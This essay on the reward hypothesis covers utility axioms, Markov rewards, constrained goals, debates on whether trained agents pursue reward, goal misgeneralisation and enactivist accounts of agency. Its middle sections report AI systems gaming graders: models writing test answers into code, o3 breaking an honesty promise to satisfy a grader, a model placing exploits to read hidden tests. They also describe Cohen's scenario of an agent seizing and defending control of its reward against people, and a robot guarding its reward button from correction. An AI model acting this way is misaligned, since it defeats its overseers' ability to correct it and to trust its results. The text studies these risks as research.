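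### Four axioms about choice

The first four axioms come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

Completeness requires an agent to compare every pair of options. Alice can prefer an apple to a banana, prefer the banana, or like them equally, but she can't have no view.

Transitivity rules out cycles. If Alice prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, she must prefer the apple to the chocolate.

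Independence concerns gambles that share an outcome. Suppose Alice prefers apples to bananas and can choose between two coins. Both give her chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other a banana. She should choose the coin with the apple, however likely heads is, because tails gives her the same thing either way.

Continuity requires that if Alice ranks the banana between the apple and the chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good to her as the banana.

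Break-even points can turn preferences into numbers. Suppose the apple is worth 1 and the chocolate 0. If Alice is indifferent between the banana and a 70% chance of the apple (with chocolate otherwise), the banana is worth 0.7. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when some utility function, u, has an average that ranks every gamble correctly. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but the preferences determine everything else.

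With these four axioms alone, Alice can always write a reward that depends on the whole history. A Markov reward needs one more axiom.

### The fifth axiom

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, concerns adding the same experience to the start of two different histories. Suppose Alice is choosing between a week at the beach and a week in the mountains, and both trips begin with the same long flight. The flight may make the choice matter less to her, but the axiom requires it to multiply the difference in value between any two continuations by the same factor, γ. This factor is between 0 and 1 and depends only on the flight. If the beach is worth 10, the mountains 6, and γ is 0.5, the beach is ahead by 4 without the flight and by 2 after it.

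Bowling and colleagues state this using gambles, so that it refers only to preferences. For any experience t and any continuations A and B, Alice must be indifferent between these two gambles:

- t followed by A, with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise B
- t followed by B, with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise A

If γ is 1, both gambles are coin tosses. One gives Alice either the flight and then the beach, or the mountains with no flight. The other gives her either the flight and then the mountains, or the beach with no flight. Since she must like the two gambles equally, she can't mind which holiday the flight delays.

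The reward follows in a few lines. Write t·A for t followed by A. The gambles have the same average utility, so multiplying both averages by 1 + γ gives

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A)

Let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and let r(t) be the utility of t alone. The equation becomes u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A).

This is the core of the Markov Reward Theorem. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ, both depending only on the latest experience, such that average utility ranks every gamble correctly and, for any experience t and any history h that follows it,

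u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

For three experiences, this gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). If γ is the same at every step, this is the ordinary discounted return. If γ is 0 for some experience, the rewards after it don't count, which is how the formula represents the end of a game.

### A pair of shoes

Suppose a robot collects shoes for Alice. A left shoe followed by a right shoe is worth 10 to her, and either shoe alone is worth 0. The reward for an experience is its utility on its own, so r(left) is 0. The recursion then gives

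u(left·right) = r(left) + γ(left)u(right) = 0 + γ(left) × 0 = 0

The pair has to be worth 0 for every γ, so no Markov reward can express Alice's goal. Her preferences break the fifth axiom because a right shoe is no better than nothing on its own, but is better by 10 after a left shoe. Multiplying a difference of 0 by any factor still gives 0.

The problem disappears if the robot's observation records the first shoe. Picking up a right shoe with a left shoe already in the bag is then a different experience from picking one up with an empty bag, so Alice can give a reward of 10 for the first and 0 for the second. If γ is 1 for picking up the left shoe, the pair is worth 0 + 1 × 10 = 10. The task of mopping one room and sweeping the other breaks the same axiom, and a similar record solves the problem there too.

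Many sensible preferences depend on what happened earlier. Most people, for example, like pasta less if they had it yesterday. The fifth axiom therefore makes more sense as a requirement on what the observations include than as a requirement of rationality.

### Why the discount has to vary

Bowling and colleagues let the discount γ vary because a fixed one can't represent some preferences that seem rational. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) described an agent that walks along the side of a cliff forever. Staying on the high path is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back.

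Suppose that, from the middle path, jumping down immediately is worth 80, and taking one step along the path before jumping is worth 70. From the high path, jumping down twice in a row is worth 70, and taking one step along the path before the two jumps is worth 60. With a fixed discount of 0.9, the reward for a step along the middle path must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, so staying there forever is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. The same calculation gives a reward of −3 for a step along the high path, and −30 for staying there forever. This makes staying on the high path worse than staying on the middle one, when it should be better. Pitis showed that this reversal happens with every fixed discount below 1.

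Varying the discount solves the problem. If a step along the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, staying there is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and taking one step before jumping is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, as required. On the middle path, a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875 work.

Pitis derived varying discounts from seven axioms: von Neumann and Morgenstern's four, plus three about planning over time. He also proved that a reward with a fixed discount can always make the right policy optimal and give it the right value. But that reward may rank suboptimal policies in the wrong order, which matters if an agent never finds the optimal one.

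*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) replaces the three planning axioms with one, memorylessness, which requires that the past not affect how someone ranks the possible futures from a given state. Each step then has a reward and a factor that multiplies everything after it. A stronger axiom, additivity, fixes the factor at 1, so that utility is the sum of the rewards. An even stronger axiom makes only the start and end states matter, which suits chess but not gymnastics, where judges score the whole performance.

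The fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues covers the first two cases. It is equivalent to additivity if γ is always 1, and to memorylessness if γ can be any number from 0 upwards. They also replaced states with histories of observations, so their theorem applies to agents that can't see the full state of their environment.

### Whose observations count?

In the theorem's basic version, the goal is subjective, and the agent can calculate the reward from its own observations. If the goal is objective, the designer ranks histories of her own observations, which may include things the agent can't see.

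Suppose Alice can see into the robot's bag, but the robot's camera shows only the shoe in front of it. The goal of collecting pairs breaks the fifth axiom over the robot's observations but satisfies it over Alice's, so she can send the robot a reward of 10 whenever it completes a pair. She also applies the discount herself, so the robot only has to maximise the sum of the rewards it receives. With a discount of 0.9 at each step, the robot receives 8.1 for a pair completed on the third step.

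This extends the theorem to more goals, but, as with the cleaning task, those goals can be hard to learn if the robot has no memory of its own.

"Subjective" also has a narrower meaning here than usual. A robot that can read its own battery charge has all the information it needs for a subjective goal of staying charged, whether or not that goal matters to the robot.

### Which axioms can a reasonable agent reject?

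In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues point out that a goal can be written as a Markov reward only if it satisfies all five axioms, and ask whether this requirement is always appropriate. Few people would defend cyclical preferences, which the transitivity axiom rules out, but the other axioms are more controversial.

One major doubt is about completeness, the requirement that any two outcomes can be ranked. Some values may not be comparable, such as happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast. The philosopher Ruth Chang notes that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass.

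The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls values incommensurable if they have no common cardinal scale, and incomparable if no positive relation, such as "better than", holds between them. The completeness axiom directly excludes only incomparability. But the four axioms together produce a numerical scale, so a goal that satisfies them can't involve incommensurable values either.

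Chang (1997) argued in *Incomparability and Practical Reason* that no two bearers of value are incomparable and that there are more ways to compare things than people commonly suppose. Completeness still fails if two options can be comparable without one being better or the two being equal. Suppose Alice can't rank a career in law above or below one in music. If she liked them equally, an extra £100 a year for the lawyer should make her prefer law, but for many people it wouldn't. She may not have worked out which she prefers, but a designer writing a reward for her would still have no ranking to use.

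The designer could still choose a reward that agrees with every comparison Alice does make. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that we can usually turn an incomplete goal into a full set of preferences, though in more than one way. But an agent given such a reward will also act on comparisons that Alice never made.

Independence is easier to reject. In a common version of an example that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, people first choose between a certain £1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of £1 million and a 10% chance of £5 million, and many take the chance of £5 million. The two choices differ only in an 89% share of the probability, for which both options pay £1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under independence,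 that shared part should make no difference, so anyone who takes the certain million should also prefer the 11% chance.

Abel and colleagues take the Allais paradox to show that independence excludes risk-sensitive goals, but this claim is too broad. Someone who values winnings by their square root is risk-averse but satisfies the first four axioms, including independence. Her goal violates only the fifth, and keeping a record of her running total fixes that. Such a record doesn't reconcile the Allais choices with independence. Treating "nothing, after turning down a guaranteed million" as a different outcome from "nothing" would, but if we can redescribe outcomes that freely, independence rules out very little.

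Bowling and colleagues accept that people often behave irrationally, but distinguish this behaviour from the goals people are pursuing. This reply is good when people make mistakes, but less convincing when someone understands the conflict between her two choices and still stands by both.

Continuity fails for strict priorities, such as putting safety ahead of any gain in speed, and for many goals that include a limit.

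### Goals with limits

In a constrained problem, the aim is to maximise one reward while keeping the averages of others above set levels. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives the example of a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while maintaining economic productivity. He thinks the problems we want to solve are usually easiest to specify this way.

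His simplest example has two states, left and right, and two rewards, which we can call profit and safety. In the left state, the agent can stay, which gives 0 profit and 0 safety, or move right, which gives 1 profit and −1 safety. In the right state, its only action gives 1 of each. Only rewards from the first step count. The agent should maximize average profit while keeping average safety at 0 or above.

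If the agent always starts on the left, it has to stay there. If it is equally likely to start in either state, it should always move, because the safety it gains when it starts on the right makes up for the safety it loses when it starts on the left. If it starts on the left 75% of the time, it should move in a third of those cases. Average safety is then 0.75 × ⅓ × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = 0, and average profit is 0.5, compared with 0.25 if it always stays when it starts on the left.

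This goal breaks independence. Staying is better than moving when the agent always starts on the left, but mixing each option equally with a start on the right reverses the ranking. The goal also breaks continuity, because a plan with an average safety of exactly 0 becomes unacceptable if we add any chance, however small, of another unsafe move.

An agent that started on the left also has to consider how likely it was to start on the right. Bowling and colleagues find this harder to accept than a violation of independence alone. They suggest that what is best after some history should not depend on pasts that never happened, and point out that constrained problems violate this principle.

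Their objection is strong for a single agent that acts once, since a passenger in an unsafe car gains nothing from the safe journey she might have had. But the same limit makes sense for a fleet's average pollution, because the other vehicles really exist. A designer could then treat the whole fleet as one agent, whose total pollution would be part of what actually happened.

Szepesvári also shows why we can't just add the safety reward to the profit with a weight, λ. Staying is then worth 0 and moving is worth 1 − λ. If λ is below 1, the agent should always move, and if it is above 1, the agent should always stay. If λ is exactly 1, all policies are equally good, including the one that always moves and breaks the limit.

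He does think that algorithms for ordinary rewards can be adapted. During learning, the algorithm raises the weight when the agent breaks the limit and lowers it otherwise. The policy has to change more slowly than the weight, or it will keep swinging between extremes. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021), Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, including Satinder Singh, reached a similar conclusion about a broader class of goals, which depend on how often the agent takes each action in each state. They showed that no fixed reward that depends only on the state and action can express these goals.

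### Reward as a notation

Abel and Ho compare rewards to sentences, which have a form (syntax) and a meaning (semantics). They treat a reward as notation whose meaning is a preference ordering. On this view, a reward of 7 means nothing without a rule for combining rewards and a rule for deriving preferences from the totals.

The same rewards can therefore produce different rankings of policies, depending on the discount factor. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 2 immediately, and another earns 3 two steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 2.43, so the second policy ranks higher. With a discount factor of 0.5, it is worth 0.75, so the first policy ranks higher.

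Different rewards can also make the same behaviour best. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, for motivation, also tries to beat the previous day's time. Suppose she gives herself a point for each minute of improvement. She could alternate between a slow run and one five minutes faster, earning 5 points every second day without getting any better. If she also loses a point for each minute she slows down, the cycle earns her nothing. Bonuses and penalties that balance in this way don't change the best behaviour.

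Abel and Ho expect researchers to find other useful ways of connecting rewards to preferences. They point to *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for optimising the whole distribution of returns and not just the average. The method adds a quantity called the stock, which keeps track of past rewards, to the state. An agent can then pursue goals such as keeping a total within a certain range. Someone who wants to eat between 1,900 and 2,100 calories a day, for example, should have another slice of bread after 1,850 calories but not after 2,090, so the value of the bread depends on the running total.

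None of these results addresses whether an agent has the goal its reward expresses. Alice could write a perfect reward for collecting pairs of shoes and give it to a robot whose learning algorithm is switched off. The reward would still represent her goal, but the robot would never learn to collect shoes.

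## Does a system trained on a reward come to want that reward?

If somebody switched on the shoe-collecting robot's learning algorithm, the robot would probably get better at collecting pairs of shoes. It might then be aiming at the shoes, the reward for them, or something else that accompanied both during training. All three are possible because of how a reward changes the system that receives it.

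### One step of training

Many algorithms, including the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, adjust the policy directly. Researchers call them policy-gradient algorithms. The simplest, REINFORCE, lets the agent act and then changes the policy's weights by this rule:

θ ← θ + α × R × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ is the weights, α sets the size of each change, and R is the reward that followed the action. The probability the policy gave action a in state s is π(a|s), and the last term is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. A large reward moves the weights a long way in that direction, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way. DeepSeek's algorithm uses the advantage in place of R, with some refinements.

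Suppose a robot that sees litter either picks it up or drives on. The probability that it picks the litter up is 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is the policy's only weight. If θ starts at 0, this probability is 0.5. When the robot picks up the litter, the last term of the rule is 1 minus the current probability, which is also 0.5. If the robot gets a reward of 1 and α is 1, θ rises to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. After another rewarded pick-up, θ is 0.88 and the probability is 0.71. If no reward arrives, R is 0 and θ doesn't change.

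Reward appears in the rule that updates the policy, but not in the policy itself, which only turns the robot's view of some litter into a probability of picking it up. If the designer stopped the reward and the updates, the robot would keep picking up litter just as often. A policy can come to represent reward if that helps it score well, but the update rule doesn't require this.

The rule also doesn't isolate what made the action good. If the litter was always in a blue room, any weights that respond to blue walls would change along with those that respond to litter.

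### Turner's argument

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained agents will generally not aim at reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably rather get the reward without doing the task than do the task without getting the reward.

His main argument is that an update strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action. Someone who enjoys a pizza with friends may have decided to go because they thought the shop was nearby and the company would be fun. The reward makes those thoughts more likely to lead to pizza again. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if they contributed to the decision. Similarly, if a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, training strengthens whatever in the robot recognises trash and grasps it.

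Suppose this robot later works out what the button does. It could press the button itself, but that would reinforce button-pressing, and it would then put away less trash. A robot that already aims at tidiness therefore has a reason to leave the button alone. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the essay, notes that the robot might still want to control the button so that nobody could change its aims. The owner would then lose the button, just as with a reward optimizer, though the robot's motive would be different.

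One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should select agents that seek reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for reproductive success and produced people who mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always comes with it. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as getting reward. This is a good reply to the claim that selection guarantees agents that seek reward, but it doesn't show that such agents are unlikely.

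Another objection appeals to theorems showing that certain algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest return. These theorems depend on conditions that real learners don't meet, such as trying every action. An agent that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself. Drugs on the other side of the world might be extremely rewarding, but a person who never tries them doesn't become addicted to them.

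Turner limits his claim to "model-free" policy-gradient methods, which don't use a model of the environment to plan. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans explicitly for reward, would seize control of that reward. But a model-free method can still produce a policy that has learned to plan, so the restriction is less helpful than it looks.

### An agent that investigates its reward

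*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would take control of the process that delivers its reward. Cohen explains the argument in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has observed fits two hypotheses, that its reward is the number on the box or that its reward is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, and the reward will match the number on the paper. To get as much reward as possible for as long as possible, the agent should then control what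 the camera sees and defend that arrangement against everyone else, including people who want the same resources for growing food.

Cohen's argument depends on six assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so seeks information that is worth more than it costs.
- It doesn't start out overwhelmingly biased towards the hypothesis about the box.
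- It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
- Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control of its reward.
- If it can win a contest with less capable opponents, such as the people trying to stop it, it probably will.

A numerical example illustrates the second assumption. Suppose the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 10%, running the test means giving up 1 unit of reward, and controlling the camera would add 0.2 at every later step. With 1,000 steps left, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20, so the test is worthwhile. With five steps left, the expected gain is only 0.1, which is less than the reward given up. This is one reason Cohen is interested in agents that care only about near-term rewards.

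A chess program would probably violate the third assumption, because "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a planet, a computer and a signal that someone could tamper with. The hypothesis about the camera adds little complexity for an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers to do its job.

The designer could hold up the paper herself and press a button to mark those rewards as false. But then the hypothesis "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button" would fit the data. Cohen thinks enough such complications might lead an agent to ignore the hypothesis, and would like someone to study this.

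### What divides them

When the interviewers put Turner's argument to Cohen, he replies that he thinks some of the disagreement is about wording. He would say that a chess program believes reward comes from winning, while others would say that it just wants to win, but he thinks both descriptions mean the same thing. He also doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to.

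Cohen's best example is an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games. It can't know each game's goal in advance, so it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of that goal. It can then consider whether the goal is the score itself or whatever the score measures. Cohen considers evolution too slow and crude a process to be a good guide to trained systems. Evolution has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a learning algorithm with a model of the world could test a policy in similarly new situations by imagining them.

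Turner and Cohen disagree about whether capable systems will plan around reward, and whether they will remain uncertain about what it refers to. Turner's trash robot already has a goal and treats reward as something that would change it, while Cohen's agent is still finding out what its goal is and treats reward as evidence. DeepMind's AdA, which experimented during its first attempts at a new task, was a small step towards Cohen's agent. A system that sees no reward after training can't run the experiment with the paper, though Cohen expects such systems to be of limited use in some settings.

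Each argument is fairly convincing for the agent it describes. Which kind of agent training produces is an empirical question.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the standard experiment on what trained agents pursue. The experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then put it in random places.

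The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level, as if its goal were to move right. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its reward was meant to teach. The reward was correctly specified, since it had always been for getting the coin, but going right had earned the same reward in training.

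The agent's success rate can hide this failure, because an agent that runs through a level will often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeats the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava. When the trained agent missed the coin, it kept going right.

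Langosco and colleagues also looked at the critic, the part of the learning system that predicts future reward. Across 950 images from the game, its predictions were much higher near the end of a level and peaked just in front of the end wall, while the presence of a coin made no measurable difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable to see whether the agent would stop there, it went through all 114 times it reached the wall. The reward was for the coin, but the policy moved right, even past the point where the critic's predictions were highest.

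In another game, the agent got reward for opening chests, which required keys. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so keys were scarce. When the researchers reversed the numbers, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use, pursuing them as a goal even though they had been useful only for opening chests.

A more varied training environment can prevent the failure in CoinRun. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere. But the designer has to know which features to vary. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The agent could not have learned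 from its training whether colour or shape mattered.

Whether "move right" counts as a goal depends on the definition. Langosco and colleagues call behaviour goal-directed if the pursuit of some reward explains it better than a fixed rule with no aim. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent which kept returning to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and about 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting position changed. Like Sutton in 2016, they define a goal by which description best predicts behaviour, though some philosophers would require more than that.

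Cohen sees goal misgeneralisation as a failure of open-mindedness. He thinks an agent that had always found the coin on the right should consider that the reward might be for getting the coin or for reaching the right-hand end, try one, and change course if no reward came. This is reasonable for an agent that still receives reward, and he expects agents that don't do it to be less capable. But the CoinRun agents couldn't learn from the test levels, because the researchers had stopped training them.

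### Do language models try to please their graders?

Unlike the CoinRun agent, which began training with no concept of reward, a language model has read about reward, grading and AI training before it receives any reward. This undermines one of Turner's arguments, that a system wouldn't think about reward early enough for training to reinforce such thoughts. In a later essay, Turner withdrew that argument and said he considered reward optimizers more likely than he had in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce them spontaneously.

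He also distinguishes reward optimisation from most of what people call reward hacking. A model that writes the expected test outputs into its program instead of solving the problem has found an unintended way to do the task. This doesn't show that it values the reward signal. He cites an Anthropic study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which researchers gradually led a model towards altering its own reward function. The model altered it in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

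Reward hacking can still affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic researchers studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite that study in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* as evidence that training on overt reward hacking makes models behave worse on prompts unlike those in training. They interpret such models as treating the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores their answers, as a separate target from doing the task.

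In a March 2026 post for OpenAI, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied how often the company's o3 model reasoned about graders and oversight while it was learning to solve difficult problems, before any safety training. They call such reasoning "metagaming". It became more common during training, even on tasks where the model's reasoning did not get longer. In one transcript, the model wrote "we only care about grade for this conversation". The model also searched its environment for a grader more often as training went on.

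Schoen and Nitishinskaya caution that successful reward hacking remained very rare in training. When they ran some of the Anthropic study's tests on o3, they found no misaligned behaviour. When the model misbehaved in other tests, they could not tell why from its written reasoning. Turner similarly notes that a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely for doing well, imitating what it has read about AI, pursuing reward as a means to something else, or valuing it for its own sake.

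A model that follows its developer behaves the same as one that follows its grader as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested what models do when their beliefs about the grader change. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, about a world in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never described how AI models respond, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

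Describing only the grader's preference had not worked, because a model told that the grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too and adopt it to please them. Describing a conflict between the grader's preference and someone else's removes this explanation. The researchers also tried the method on short programming tasks with three models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it identified the right target each time.

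In one test of o3, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a programming task. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 sets of coding tests, o3 also became more likely to follow the grader's supposed preferences on matters as trivial as quotation marks, while its choices between other authorities changed much less. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to hack its rewards increased its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

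This is the best evidence so far that training can make a model's behaviour depend on what it thinks the grader rewards. The models acquired the new belief by reading documents, without any new reward, so habits left by past rewards can't fully explain the change in behaviour, and the models had to use some representation of what the grader rewards.

The late version of o3 still falls short of the reward optimizer that Turner predicts we won't see. His test requires a system that usually chooses reward over completing the task and tries to influence the reward signal itself. o3 broke its promise to complete the task, and it didn't need to interfere with the grader. Højmark and colleagues also say that their measure can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. Their o3 results come from versions without safety training,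 mostly on programming tasks, and the researchers can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favoured the grader.

There are signs of similar behaviour elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, including some where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader lowered its training reward, which suggests that the representation had helped it score well. Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

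The reward used in training, the goal a system learns and its designer's intention can therefore all differ. CoinRun's reward matched its designers' intention, but the agent learned to move to the right. A model that writes test answers into its program earns the reward without doing what its designer intended. A model that aims for its grader's approval may do both until the grader makes a mistake. So we can't tell from the training reward alone which goal a system has, or whether it has one.

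## Why do enactivists deny that a reward set from outside is the agent's own goal?

Enactivists deny that the goal a system learns from its reward is the system's own, whatever that goal is. In their diagram of agent and environment, reinforcement learning researchers put both a squirrel's hunger and a can-collecting robot's can count outside the decision-maker. Enactivists think the diagram leaves out the fact that the squirrel needs food to go on existing, while the robot is still the same robot if it finds no cans.

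### Metabolism and concern

The philosopher Hans Jonas developed the argument in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), starting from metabolism. An organism stays alive only as long as it keeps replacing its own matter, whereas a stone lasts by keeping the matter it has.

Jonas used this difference to criticise cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, as Froese and Ziemke (2009) explain in *Enactive artificial intelligence*. A target-seeking torpedo senses a ship and steers towards it, so we can describe it as having a goal, but it still exists when it is switched off. An organism has to stay active to exist, and because it might fail, Jonas thought it had something to be concerned about. Enactivists call a system precarious if it would cease to exist without its own activity.

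Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, combined Jonas's philosophy with the biological theory of autopoiesis, or self-production. Francisco Varela and Humberto Maturana had introduced the term in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, which keep the network running and separate it from its surroundings. In a cell, for example, metabolism produces the membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals together so that metabolism can continue. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it produces cars rather than its own parts.

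Weber and Varela argue that a system of this kind has a purpose of its own, which is to maintain itself. Many biologists treat talk of purpose as a convenient way to describe the results of natural selection. Weber and Varela reply that selection explains why an organism looks designed, whereas the organism's own purpose comes from producing itself. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* examines a related position, the organisational approach, which also bases biological purpose on self-maintenance.

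Enactivists use the example of a bacterium swimming towards sucrose. Sucrose is food for the bacterium because its metabolism can use sucrose to stay alive, not because of anything in the chemistry of sucrose itself. Enactivists call this sense-making, which means relating to things as good or bad for one's own continued existence. They call the standard intrinsic normativity because it comes from the bacterium and not from an observer.

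Weber and Varela go further and say that even the simplest organisms have a subjective perspective. They argue partly from our own experience. We know what it is like to want to go on living, and they think this lets us recognise the same striving in a bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical. This is the least convincing part of their case. A bacterium can fail to keep itself going whether or not it wants anything, so the fact that its behaviour can succeed or fail doesn't show that it cares about the outcome.

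### Why self-production needs adaptivity

Autopoiesis is all or nothing. A cell that can survive at any temperature between 10 and 40 degrees produces itself at 39 degrees just as it does at 25, so autopoiesis alone doesn't make 39 degrees worse for it. The theory can explain why death is bad for the cell, but not why anything short of death would be.

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argued that sense-making also requires adaptivity. An adaptive system can tell whether a change is moving it toward or away from the limits of what it can survive, and it acts to reverse dangerous changes before it reaches those limits. If our cell at 36 degrees swims to cooler water when it is warming but stays put when it is cooling, then warming counts as bad for the cell long before the heat kills it.

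A candle flame shows why self-maintenance isn't sufficient. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that keeps it burning, so it is precarious and helps to keep itself going, but it does nothing different when the wax is about to run out. A thermostat, by contrast, corrects deviations from 20 degrees, but it would continue to exist just as well if the temperature stayed at 10.

### Three conditions for agency

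In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned these ideas into three conditions for agency: an agent must be an individual, be the source of its actions, and have its own norms. Abel and colleagues later borrowed these conditions.

A system has individuality when its own activity separates what belongs to it from what doesn't. The desk, lamp and computer in an office form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore think some systems must pick themselves out. They describe such a system as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, helps keep at least one other going, and would run down on its own.

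They call the second condition interactional asymmetry. Let S be the state of the system and E the state of its environment. Each changes in a way that depends on both:

dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

These equations treat the two sides alike. The system breaks the symmetry when, for a time, its own state changes a condition, p, that affects how the two interact:

Δp = H(S)

A diver who jumps off a cliff uses her muscles to change p, and gravity then causes almost all of her motion. Someone who slips off the same cliff moves through the air in much the same way but did not bring about the change in p. The same distinction explains why a bird can be acting when it glides, even though the wind supplies most of the energy.

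The third condition, normativity, requires the system to regulate the interaction according to a standard that comes from its own organisation, so that it can succeed or fail. A planet doesn't meet this condition because it can't fail to follow the laws of physics. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) similarly argues that in agents, norms take the place of laws and goals take the place of equilibria. A cell, for example, has to stay out of equilibrium with its surroundings to remain alive.

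Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to several cases:

| Case | An individual? | Source of the interaction? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person's Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
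| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answers are about particular interactions. The person with the tremor is an agent in other respects, and so is the kitten when it looks for its mother.

The can-collecting robot meets the asymmetry condition reasonably well, since it drives its own wheels. It fails the other two because it doesn't produce or repair its own parts, and because a designer chose the standard by which its behaviour succeeds or fails.

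For enactivists, moving the reward calculation inside the robot wouldn't make the reward the robot's own goal. Barandiaran and colleagues say in a footnote that a subsystem which regulates behaviour by a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the whole system, acts as an external constraint on that system even if it is physically inside it. Enactivists therefore use "outside" differently from Sutton and Barto, who count whatever the agent can't change arbitrarily as outside it.

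### The argument in steps

We can now set out the argument against reward learners:

1. A goal is a system's own only if the standard of success and failure comes from the system itself.
2. A standard comes from the system itself only if the system is precarious and regulates its activity to keep itself going.
3. An ordinary reward learner goes on existing whatever it does and whatever reward it gets.
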